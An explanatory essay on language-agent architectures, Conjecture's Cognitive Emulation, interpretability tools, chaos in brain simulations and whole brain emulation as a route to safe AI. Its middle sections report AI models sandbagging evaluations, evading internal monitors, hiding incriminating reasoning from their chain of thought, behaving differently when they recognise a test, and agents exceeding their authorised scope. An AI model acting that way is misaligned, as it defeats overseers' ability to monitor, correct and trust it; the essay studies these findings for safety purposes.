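A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent that can complete a long task, developers add memory, tools and a program that calls the model repeatedly. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues pointed out how closely these agents resemble older cognitive architectures and proposed a common framework called CoALA.

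A CoALA agent has a working memory for its current goal, recent observations and intermediate results. It can also have three long-term stores: episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for the code and rules that run the agent. The agent uses internal actions to read from these stores, save new information to them or reason about the contents of working memory. It uses external actions to affect the outside world.

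Suppose a shop asks such an agent to deal with a customer who paid twice. One way to organise the work is this:

1. A program puts the complaint into working memory. The agent retrieves the refund policy from semantic memory and a similar case from episodic memory.
2. The language model proposes three actions: refund the money, check the payment records or ask the customer for a receipt.
3. The language model rates each proposal, and the program selects the one with the highest rating, which is to check the records.
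4. The program runs the search and adds the result to working memory. The cycle then starts again.
5. After the refund, the agent saves a summary of the case for later use.

The cycle resembles ACT-R's, but a language model replaces the rules. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes it as a "probabilistic production system" for this reason. The comparison is helpful but hides a large difference in how an action's probability is computed. ACT-R computes it from a few labelled numbers, while a language model uses billions of weights, none of which an engineer could identify as the estimated value of a refund.

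Some developers reuse parts of ACT-R more directly. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) applies ACT-R's activation equation to personalised recommendations, so the system's suggestions depend partly on how recently and how often a person has used something. The system has no language model, and its memory activations are still easy to calculate by hand.

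In the most advanced agents, the network handles more of the work, including planning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, can fill in online forms and update customer records. Before acting, it produces a chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps that often includes a plan. Because the planner is no longer a separate module, engineers cannot take it out and test it alone. Conventional software still gives Astra its tools and limits its access, and a separate system monitors it whenever it uses tools.

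### What people can specify, record and replace

| Part of the agent | Can people specify it? | Can they record what it does? | Can they replace it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The format, but not everything the network writes there | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term stores | The rules for reading and writing | Yes | Yes, even one entry at a time |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Yes, every use | Yes |
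| Order of the cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network | Only loosely, through training and instructions | Its inputs, outputs and internal numbers | Yes, but any decision may change |

The conventional parts allow firm limits. If the refund tool rejects payments above €100, the agent cannot use that tool to make a larger one, whatever the language model produces. But limiting each action does not limit their combined effect. The agent could refund €300 in three payments of €100. To prevent that, the shop would also need a limit per customer, and would have to foresee this or add the limit after the mistake.

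A complete record makes mistakes easier to find. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The record may show that step 62 was the first wrong one and that the refund policy was in working memory at that point, but it won't show why the network didn't follow the policy. If a rule in ACT-R fires at the wrong time, an engineer can correct its conditions. With a language model, the engineer has to reword the instructions or retrain the network, and as with a surrogate, fixing one case can change others.

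Having the language model check its own proposals catches only some errors. A model that misapplies the policy when it proposes a refund may repeat the error when it rates the proposal. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the refund amount with the payment records would be a more independent check, but many decisions cannot be tested so simply.

### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022, wanted to minimise the unreadable part of AI systems. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that are good at chess, for example, "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The proposal called for emulating the steps of human reasoning rather than simulating neurons, and either ordinary code or a trained network could perform each step. At the level of those steps, this is close to emulation in Sandberg and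 Bostrom's sense.

Conjecture used "Magic" for any computation that works without people understanding how. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic but wanted developers to keep track of every instance. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code as "unsafe" if it lacks the usual memory protections.

Proponents argued that if a system consists of steps that people understand, its builders can foresee its abilities and keep them near the human level. Developers cannot tell in advance what a larger trained network will be able to do, and users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after OpenAI released it. Laws and institutions work tolerably well for beings with human abilities, so proponents expected them to work for a system kept near that level too. An organisation should even be able to replace a staff member with such a system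 and notice little change. People could then use these systems to solve the harder problem of making more powerful AI safe.

An emulated person might also behave like a human, but Conjecture pointed out that the emulation would still be a black box, so people would have to trust the copying process. Conjecture wanted a system that people could understand directly.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gave a more practical version. Developers would divide a task into steps described in plain language, which users could read and edit. Language models trained for narrow purposes would do some of the steps, and a person would stay involved throughout. Conjecture ruled out both autonomous agents and training a single network to do a whole task. It said people would then have guarantees about what the system would do and why, but neither document reports a test of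 this.

### Objections, and what became of the proposal

Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong asked for a concrete research plan. Conjecture had withheld technical details because it feared helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. One reader replied that without those details the proposal sounded like a wish, and added that much of the safety problem would be gone if developers already knew how to build capable systems without Magic.

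Others doubted that such a system could compete. AI researchers had tried to write down human reasoning for decades before deep learning, with much weaker results. In its own footnotes, Conjecture gives the example of AlphaZero, a trained program that plays chess far better than Deep Blue, which relied heavily on hand-made design. Conjecture also admitted that its path would be slower. This weakens the proposal even if its safety argument is right, because a safe system can't prevent the danger from an unsafe one built years earlier.

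A further objection was that dividing a system into modules does not automatically make it understandable. Its developers have to show that each design is understandable, and whether they can depends on the steps involved. A person can check in seconds whether a language model has copied the right date from a contract. But if the step is "decide whether this business plan is sound", the difficult judgement still happens inside the network, and labelling the step only identifies where. Cognitive Emulation would therefore work best for jobs that people can already divide into checkable pieces.

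Some readers also questioned whether human-like reasoning is safe enough, since people can be hard to understand and easy to manipulate, and software with human abilities could run quickly in thousands of copies. A defender of the plan answered that engineers could read and change every connection in such a system, restore an earlier state and repeat a test thousands of times, none of which they can do with a person. This would give engineers more control than they have over a person, but they already have the same advantage with ordinary language models.

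By 2025 Conjecture was using *Tactics*, its tool for building AI automations whose every step users could review, as the foundation for Cognitive Emulation, and was looking for partners. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. The closure doesn't prove that the idea was wrong, but leading agents are still built around large trained networks, so people's control over these agents depends partly on how well people can interpret the networks.

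### Reading a network from the inside

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new way to do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates these numbers into the words they make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

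To build it, they measured how a small change in the numbers at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

word scores = W · J · h

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, J is the average effect on the final layer, and W is the part of the model that converts the final layer into a score for every word. Averaging matters because a change might make "trick" more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. If a change of one unit raises the score of "trick" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, the average effect is 2, so a value of 0.5 adds 1 to the score.

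The highest-scoring words can show intermediate results that never appear in the output. When the group asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in its middle layers as it counted. In another example, the lens showed that the model had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to insert instructions covertly.

The group also tried the tool on models whose misbehaviour other researchers might want to detect. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When the group removed these representations, previously hidden malicious tendencies sometimes emerged. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, and a tool that detects the difference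 would make models more predictable.

These words also affect the model's reasoning. When the group suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, the group trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the group removed the ethical concepts from its middle layers.

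However, the basic version of the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, which is a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The lens also misses most of the model's internal features, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Finding no worrying words is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Engineers also can't predict the model's next action from a readable word such as "trick", whereas they could from a rule in ACT-R.

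The research comes from the company that makes the model, though it had some outside scrutiny. After several rounds of questions that led to changes in the ongoing work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Developers look for signs of harmful plans in a model's chain of thought, which is easier to read than a network's internal numbers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has become less reliable with Astra, which has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.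 The accompanying technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and believes this mainly limits the problem to tasks that need little reasoning.

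Astra's behaviour improved over the same period. During 2026, laboratories' own agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions, some against outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company responded to one such incident by designing a test of whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. Sol, running without its public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

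A drop from 48% to zero is large, but the failure rates it rules out depend on the number of trials. Zero failures in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, at which an agent performing millions of tasks would fail often. The test also covers only one kind of failure, which OpenAI already knew about. If the monitors relied on the chain of thought, the number of flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour became harder to notice. This probably doesn't explain the whole decrease, because monitors usually have access to an agent's actions too.

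OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a network's behaviour besides reading its chain of thought. The Jacobian lens is one candidate, because a plan missing from the written reasoning might still show up in the middle layers. OpenAI's overview reports no such test on Astra.

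## What one extra spike does to a simulated brain

In a simulated brain, researchers can add a single spike, leave everything else unchanged, and watch the effect. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) did this in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* and found that one extra spike changed the firing of the whole network within half a second. This limits how far ahead anyone can predict a brain model's exact activity. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can predict the model's typical behaviour.

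### A million neurons, run twice

The model represents the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. It has one million neurons of 22 types and almost half a billion synapses, and it divides each neuron into compartments. Its long-distance wiring follows a scan of a human brain, its local circuits are based on the visual cortex of cats, and its neurons fire like those of rats. It has about one neuron for every 17,000 in a human brain outside the cerebellum, so it does not emulate any person's brain. Unlike the Digital Brain, it includes plasticity and the effects of dopamine. A cluster of 60 processors took one minute to compute each simulated second.

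When Izhikevich and Edelman first started the network with a few random spikes, the activity soon died out. They then made every synapse release its transmitter at random about once a second for 30 simulated minutes, while plasticity reshaped the connections. After that, the network stayed active without any random input. They ran it for another 30 simulated minutes, saved the result and used it as the starting point for most later experiments. This meant they didn't have to repeat the preparation before each run, which would take two and a half days at a slowdown factor of 60.

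The experiment compared two runs of the model from the same state, one of which included an extra spike from a single neuron in the frontal cortex. The total electrical activity in the two runs looked the same at first and then diverged, with the difference reaching one standard deviation after 400 milliseconds on average. The extra spike made some neurons fire when they would have been silent and others miss a spike, and these changes spread until they had reached every neuron.

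Removing a spike had the same effect as adding one, and the neuron's type and location made no significant difference. An extra input at one synapse was a weaker disturbance that took longer to spread and often changed nothing.

### How a tiny difference grows

Suppose two runs differ slightly in the voltage of one neuron, and the difference doubles every 5 milliseconds. The table shows how long it takes to reach 1 millivolt:

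| Difference at the start, in millivolts | Doublings needed | Time to reach 1 millivolt |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 50 milliseconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 100 milliseconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 150 milliseconds |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 200 milliseconds |

Making the starting voltage a thousand times more accurate keeps the error below 1 millivolt for only another 50 milliseconds. Keeping it below 1 millivolt for a second would require knowing the starting voltage to within about 10⁻⁶⁰ millivolts. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so near −65 millivolts they can't distinguish values less than about 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts apart. In this example, rounding alone would push the error above 1 millivolt in under a quarter of a second.

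The doubling time in the example is invented, but models can diverge that fast or faster. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, removed one spike from networks of inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons and measured how quickly the altered run separated from the original. The difference grew exponentially at a rate of about

λ ≈ 0.9 · K · ν

where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the average firing rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / λ. With 100 inputs and one spike per second, that is about 8 milliseconds. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes per second, it is less than a tenth of a millisecond.

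In the same networks, however, a small enough error died out. Each possible course of activity had a narrow zone around it, and activity that stayed within the zone returned to that course. The zone shrinks as the network grows, so in a very large network almost no error would be small enough to die out. With other kinds of neuron model, small errors do not die out this way. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found ordinary chaos, in which even the smallest errors grow, in networks with no outside source of randomness.

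How fast errors grow also depends on how abruptly each neuron's spike begins. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) built a neuron model with an adjustable spike onset. In random networks, a very sharp onset greatly reduced chaos but hardly changed firing rates or the irregularity of the spikes. It also reduced chaos in a version of the 77,169-neuron cortical circuit that research groups use to compare machines. Those groups check a simulation by its firing statistics, so two models could both pass and still differ greatly in how sensitive they are to one extra spike.

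### One spike in living cortex

In 2010, Michael London and colleagues reported from experiments in rats that one added spike in a cortical neuron sets off a cascade of further spikes. In *Single synaptic inputs drive high-precision action potentials* (2018), Jouhanneau, Kremkow and Poulet made one excitatory neuron in a mouse's cortex fire once and recorded from its neighbours to see which responded. Only fast inhibitory cells called PV neurons did so reliably. Each PV neuron that received input from the excitatory cell fired an average of 0.17 extra spikes within 5 milliseconds. The excitatory cells connected to 44% of the PV neurons tested, so by these figures one spike causes about seven more for every hundred PV neurons nearby.

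These extra spikes then inhibited the surrounding excitatory cells, which fired less over the next 30 milliseconds. Such inhibition keeps average activity from escalating, but it does not undo the disturbance, because preventing a spike also changes the network's activity. When Monteforte and Wolf removed one spike from their networks, a single extra spike made up for it. The total number of spikes was almost unchanged, but the two runs still diverged.

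Nobody has watched a single spike spread through an entire living brain, so the 400-millisecond figure describes a model. That model also received no sensory input, and such input could hold activity closer to one course. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The response varied less from one touch to the next than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Activity in cortex that receives strong input may therefore be much more repeatable than activity in a model that receives none.

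### What people can still predict

A deterministic program repeats its spikes exactly when it is rerun, but the spikes can still look random. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow a fixed rule, but the statistics of their spikes resemble those of random events. The resemblance holds even while the network is storing a memory and receives no external noise.

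The activity can be hard to forecast even though it is deterministic. A formula gives every spike time of a single neuron with steady input, but nobody knows such a shortcut for a large network, so people have to compute its steps one after another. A faster copy could run ahead and show what the original will do, but only if it receives exactly the same input. If an emulated person were talking to someone, nobody would know that input in advance, and one unexpected spike from the ear could make the forecast wrong.

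The average behaviour may still be stable. The network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* infers the likely causes of its input signals. Weak noise clearly shifted its spike times but had almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Noise 30 times stronger altered the whole pattern of activity but made the answers only modestly worse.

It's unclear how far this applies to decisions in a whole brain. Izhikevich and Edelman thought their result could mean either that single spikes are too volatile to matter and only the statistics count, or that every spike helps determine what the animal does at a given moment. In support of the second reading, they cite experiments in which people noticed stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats responded to stimulation of single cortical neurons. The two readings could both be true of the same brain. A person who strongly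 prefers tea will probably choose it whatever one neuron does, but one neuron could tip a nearly even choice.

### Why the same code can give different spikes

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

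In a brain simulation, the order in which the computer adds numbers can decide whether a neuron fires. Suppose the computer keeps only three digits, and a neuron fires if its inputs add up to more than 100.5. It receives inputs of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If the program starts with 100 and adds the small inputs one at a time, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time, and the neuron doesn't fire. If it adds the two small inputs first, it gets 100.8, rounds this up to 101, and the neuron fires. Real programs keep about 16 digits, so this happens far less often, but a large simulation performs a huge number of additions, and one changed spike is enough to alter the activity that follows.

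The order can vary when many processors work in parallel and each adds its spikes as soon as they arrive. A slightly slower message then changes the sum. Engineers can prevent this in several ways:

- They can make every processor wait until all the spikes for a step have arrived, then add them in a fixed order.
- They can store the inputs as whole numbers, which give the same total in any order as long as the total fits into the available bits.
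- They can save the starting value of each random number generator, and give each neuron its own, so that the numbers do not depend on which processor simulates the neuron.
- They can record every outside input together with the time step at which it arrived.

The waiting slows the simulation, and none of these measures makes analogue hardware such as BrainScaleS repeatable. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, add that numerical accuracy can strongly affect how a network behaves, and that modellers often choose the time step by rule of thumb. A simulation can therefore give the same result on every run and still contain numerical errors.

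### Language models have a milder version of the problem

A language model gives every possible next token a score. When users set its "temperature" to zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs.

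The company Thinking Machines Lab investigated the cause in 2025 and concluded that it was mainly the varying load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may group its additions differently for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 50. One user's request can therefore change the rounding in another user's answer.

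Usually this has no visible effect, because the same token still has the highest score. But if two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ completely, much as one extra spike changes everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that does its sums the same way for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this into SGLang, a program for running language models. The change made the models 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% in the lab's own version. Users can also fix the random choices separately for each request, so that answers repeat even at higher temperatures. Both kinds of system can produce repeatable runs, but they run more slowly when they do.

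### Testing a model that cannot match the spikes

If two runs of the same model diverge within half a second, nobody can expect a model to match a living brain's spikes for long. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation do something the original brain might have done. A simulation's errors are therefore acceptable if they stay below the noise floor, the level of small random disturbances always present in a living brain.

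This changes how researchers should score a model. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times on average in response to a picture, and the count typically differs from that average by 2. A program that always predicts 10 will have a typical error of 2. A perfect emulation has random variation of its own, so its count will typically differ from the real one by about 2.8 (the square root of 2² + 2²), which is a worse score. But two showings to the real brain differ by the same amount, and because of this noise floor, researchers should compare the emulation's error with that difference.

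In ZAPBench, a public test based on recordings from the brain of a larval zebrafish, models forecast activity up to 30 seconds ahead, 75 times as long as Izhikevich and Edelman's runs took to separate. Such forecasts are possible because the task does not require exact spikes, and slow changes in activity can remain predictable long after spike timing has become unpredictable. Zanichelli and colleagues note that calcium imaging, which records the glow of active cells, now covers nearly the whole brain of this animal, though not spike by spike.

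The noise floor can also be too loose a standard. After a few seconds, the original brain might have produced any of very many spike patterns, so a model with the right firing rates but the wrong memories could pass if researchers compared only spike statistics.

Linssen and Koene therefore want to test an emulated person on a wide range of skills as well as on neural activity. They admit that it is hard to combine the results into one measure of fidelity. To measure the noise floor for a skill, researchers need to test the original person several times under similar conditions. Current methods of mapping a brain's synapses require a dead brain, so researchers would have to finish these tests before the scan.

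### Pausing, copying, restoring and reading

Because a simulated brain is software, people can control it in ways they can't control a living one. They can pause it between two time steps, and it can't notice the pause because nothing in it changes until the next step. If the simulation controls a robot, they also have to stop the robot safely.

Restoring a saved state undoes everything that has happened since, including anything the brain has learned. Saving and restoring a model of a million neurons is easy. For a human emulation, the synapses alone could take up 5.4 petabytes by the estimate discussed earlier, and a storage system that writes one terabyte per second would need an hour and a half to save them. Engineers therefore could not save the emulation's state continuously, and a reset might erase hours of harmless experience along with the fault.

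Copying a simulated brain helps most with predicting its behavior. Engineers could start 100 copies from the same state, give each slightly different noise and count how many make each choice. If 93 of them refuse a bribe, the true rate for that situation is probably within about 5 percentage points of 93%. Nobody can run this test on a living person, who would remember the earlier attempts. But copies that go on to have different experiences soon differ in every spike, and later in what they have learned, so a test of one becomes less and less useful for predicting the others. The test also doesn't show whether a copied person would stay trustworthy through such changes.

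Sensitivity to single spikes also makes corrections harder to check. Suppose an engineer weakens a few synapses to stop a fault, and the fault does not appear in the next run. It may have vanished by chance, because any change, even a useless one, would have altered all the later spikes. If the fault normally appears in 20% of runs and the correction halves that rate, the engineer would need, by a standard calculation, about 200 runs with the correction and 200 without it to detect the improvement reliably.

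Engineers can also read every variable, but the amount of data is a problem. For each simulated second, recording a four-byte voltage 10,000 times for each of 86 billion neurons would produce 3.4 petabytes.

Even a complete record of a simulated brain's activity can be hard to interpret. Izhikevich and Edelman had access to everything in their model and still wrote that it was unclear how to interpret its sensitivity to one spike. Engelken and colleagues asked how many independent numbers it takes to describe the states that a network actually visits. A common method, based on how the activity of pairs of neurons varies together, greatly overestimated this number. The data included every spike, but comparing pairs could not reveal all the ways the neurons depended on one another.

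## The proposal to use emulated people as safe artificial intelligence

People can pause, copy and reset a simulated brain because it is software. If it copied a particular person's brain, they might also have reason to trust it, since people have long experience of dealing with one another. Some authors have therefore proposed emulating trustworthy humans as a safer way to reach powerful AI. No human emulation exists to test the idea, so the debate relies on analogies with medicine, history and present AI. Some critics think even working towards an emulation is dangerous.

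### Why an emulated person might be easier to trust

Developers of a powerful AI system need to give it goals that are acceptable to people, a problem that researchers call alignment. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how anyone could specify fairness or happiness for a machine. An emulation would start with the motives of the person whose brain was scanned. If that person is kind and honest, an accurate copy should be too.

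An emulation's behaviour should also stay within a familiar human range. Eth expects psychology and psychiatry to help people screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. He adds that none of the billions of people with human-level intelligence has taken over the world. People would probably have time to stop a dangerous emulation, because the brain's tangled structure makes an emulation hard to improve quickly.

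Builders of an emulation would also need less theory of intelligence. In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests they might preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph these through microscopes. Software would extract the connections, combine them with models of the various types of neuron, and run the result on a supercomputer. Bostrom writes that this would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". That advantage has since shrunk, because companies now train very capable neural networks without a theory of how they work.

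The idea still has supporters. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about one such plan, and its participants include Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart. The dialogue's organiser considered the plan "huge if true" but found that few people knew about it.

### Bostrom's reservations

Bostrom discussed emulation at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's 2015 summary of the relevant pages, lists three possible benefits and his doubts about each:

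| Possible benefit | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|
| People understand better how emulations will perform | They know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design AI to be understandable |
| Emulations inherit human values | This may take a more accurate copy than useful work does, and humans are often not very nice |
| Change would be slower after the first emulation | It might not be, and slow change makes it more likely that several rival powers emerge |

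Bostrom also worried about what would come before and after an emulation. A process accurate enough to preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality would take a long time to develop. Before that, he writes in The Conversation, a cruder process would produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Even earlier, researchers' work would probably lead to brain-inspired AI. He compares building such AI to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, because its developers could succeed without understanding what they had built.

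Even after brains had been emulated, somebody would still build engineered AI, which does not copy the brain. It would probably become more powerful than the emulations, because a brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve them. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom saw reasons why the second might go better: the new AI would stand out less among many fast emulations, and emulations smarter than today's humans might be better at controlling it.

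Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to engineered AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Developing emulation first carries a 5% risk, and the later transition to engineered AI, with emulated people helping, carries a 15% risk. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%, so developing emulation first is safer. But if the emulated people lower the later risk only to 26%, the advantage disappears. It also disappears if the emulation project has a 35% chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead, and that AI carries a 50% risk. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear.

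### Eth's ranking of the three routes

Eth compared the same three routes and ranked emulation as the safest:

| Route | What developers take from the brain | Main safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | One person's brain in detail | The copy has to be accurate, and the person has to be trustworthy |
| Engineered AI | Little or nothing | Developers have to specify or teach its values |
| Brain-inspired AI | Some principles of its organisation | It is messy and has no built-in compassion |

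Eth and Bostrom both rank AI that only partly resembles a brain as the least safe option. They argue that the more an AI resembles a brain, the messier it is and the harder it is for developers to give it the values they choose. It inherits human values only if the resemblance is very close, so a partial copy would be messy and still lack those values. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like and then rises steeply near a full copy. The curve illustrates the argument and is not based on measurements.

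Engineered AI has also turned out differently than Bostrom hoped. He wanted developers to work from first principles and prove theorems about their systems, but today's leading systems are trained networks whose inner workings people only partly understand. These networks are messy too, so the main objection to brain-inspired AI now seems to be that it would lack compassion, which engineered AI might also lack.

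Eth responds to the problem of two transitions by arguing that emulated people would be the right team to build engineered AI. The public would probably want especially intelligent and ethical candidates for the first scans. Their copies could think faster than other people and give an AI far more feedback about human values. Eth draws on *The Age of Em* (2016) by the economist Robin Hanson, who predicts that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today.

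However, Hanson's emulations get their jobs because they are profitable, not because they are good. Eth acknowledges that firms in such a competitive economy might be tempted to skip safeguards. He also cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. The corrected estimate discussed earlier is at most a few times faster, so a team of emulated researchers might have little extra time to think.

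To keep the research from producing brain-inspired AI first, Eth wants to speed up the development of nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside a living brain. He thinks emulation needs the detail these probes would provide, while brain-inspired AI could be built from general principles. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that slicing brains and experimenting on neurons in the laboratory might be enough for emulation. Suppose that, without the probes, brain-inspired AI would arrive in 30 years, emulation in 32 and engineered AI in 40. If the probes saved four years on brain-inspired AI and eight on emulation, emulation would come first, after 24 years. But if engineered AI arrived in ten years, it would come first with or without the probes.

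### Byrnes's alternative: design the drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, is looking for a safe way to follow the route that Bostrom and Eth rank last. He explains his approach in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that the core of our innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, is in what he calls the Steering Subsystem. He argues that if those drives allow humans to be nice, a sufficiently human-like AI could be nice too.

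In an AI, the counterpart of these drives is the reward function, the rule that scores what happens and so determines what the system learns to pursue. Suppose a household robot earns a point for every smile its camera detects. It may learn to be helpful, or to stare at a poster of smiling faces. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, and might only help the robot find the poster sooner. Byrnes says people can build powerful AI without solving this problem, and that most researchers in the field ignore it. He therefore wants to work out how the brain's reward function produces concern for others.

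According to Byrnes, the Steering Subsystem consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and biologists carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers could use a connectome to choose which groups to study first, but they could not identify the ones that produce compassion from the connectome alone.

This approach offers control over what an AI wants but much less predictability. Byrnes accepts that people could not foresee what a superintelligent AI with a good disposition would decide, just as parents can't foresee everything their children's generation will do. Benson-Tilsen replies that children share human values because they are human, whereas a newly designed mind might not. Developers would also have to know whether the AI's values survive when it reflects on them and changes itself. Nobody has tested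 an AI with a full set of human-like drives. Byrnes expects that efforts to solve alignment will fail, though he sees no better option.

### What an inaccurate copy might be like

The case for emulation assumes that the copy behaves like the original. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 LessWrong post that also contains the cost estimate examined earlier, doubts this. Its author, who posts as djbinder, separates how neurons respond from moment to moment from how they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment responses seem robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower changes, on which learning and memory depend, seem much more sensitive:

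- Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions.
- Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories.
- A change of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects a person's style of thinking.
- Lack of sleep disrupts the storage of memories.

The post argues that if the rules for these changes are slightly wrong, an emulation might resemble someone under the long-term influence of a drug or, in a worse case, be "effectively drunk or insane". Eth, by contrast, expects minor mistakes to be tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances.

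Both may be right about different kinds of error. Suppose a model neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and gets each one wrong by about 10%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.1%. But if a faulty learning rule makes every input 10% too strong, the total is off by 10%. We can infer little about this second kind of error from the survival of people with brain injuries, because it resembles the effect of a drug more than an injury.

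The drug evidence suggests that an emulation could easily have a different personality from the original, but it doesn't show that a flawed copy would be dangerous. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain as honest as before, and people with either version of COMT lead ordinary lives. A simulation could also enter states that no living brain can reach. Psychiatric screening might miss any resulting problems, because psychiatrists developed their tests on living people.

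Conventional components could make the mismatch worse. Benson-Tilsen expects builders to use machine learning wherever they cannot measure what a neuron does. The result might act like a human for 30 seconds but gradually become alien as its inhuman learning rules take effect. This is conjecture about humans, but Lappalainen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their fly networks, which performed almost equally well but worked differently inside.

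Builders could avoid the problem by leaving out learning. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post expects early emulations to imitate a person only for a short time, and suggests that many such emulations could work together on larger problems. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a person emulated for 30 seconds would be much more useful than a modern language model.

### Whether people stay reliable

Even a perfect copy of a good person would live in circumstances that no one has experienced. It might have thousands of duplicates, no body and more power than any politician. Djbinder doubts that people would remain trustworthy under such conditions. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post points out that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and expects similar inequality between enhanced emulations and everyone else.

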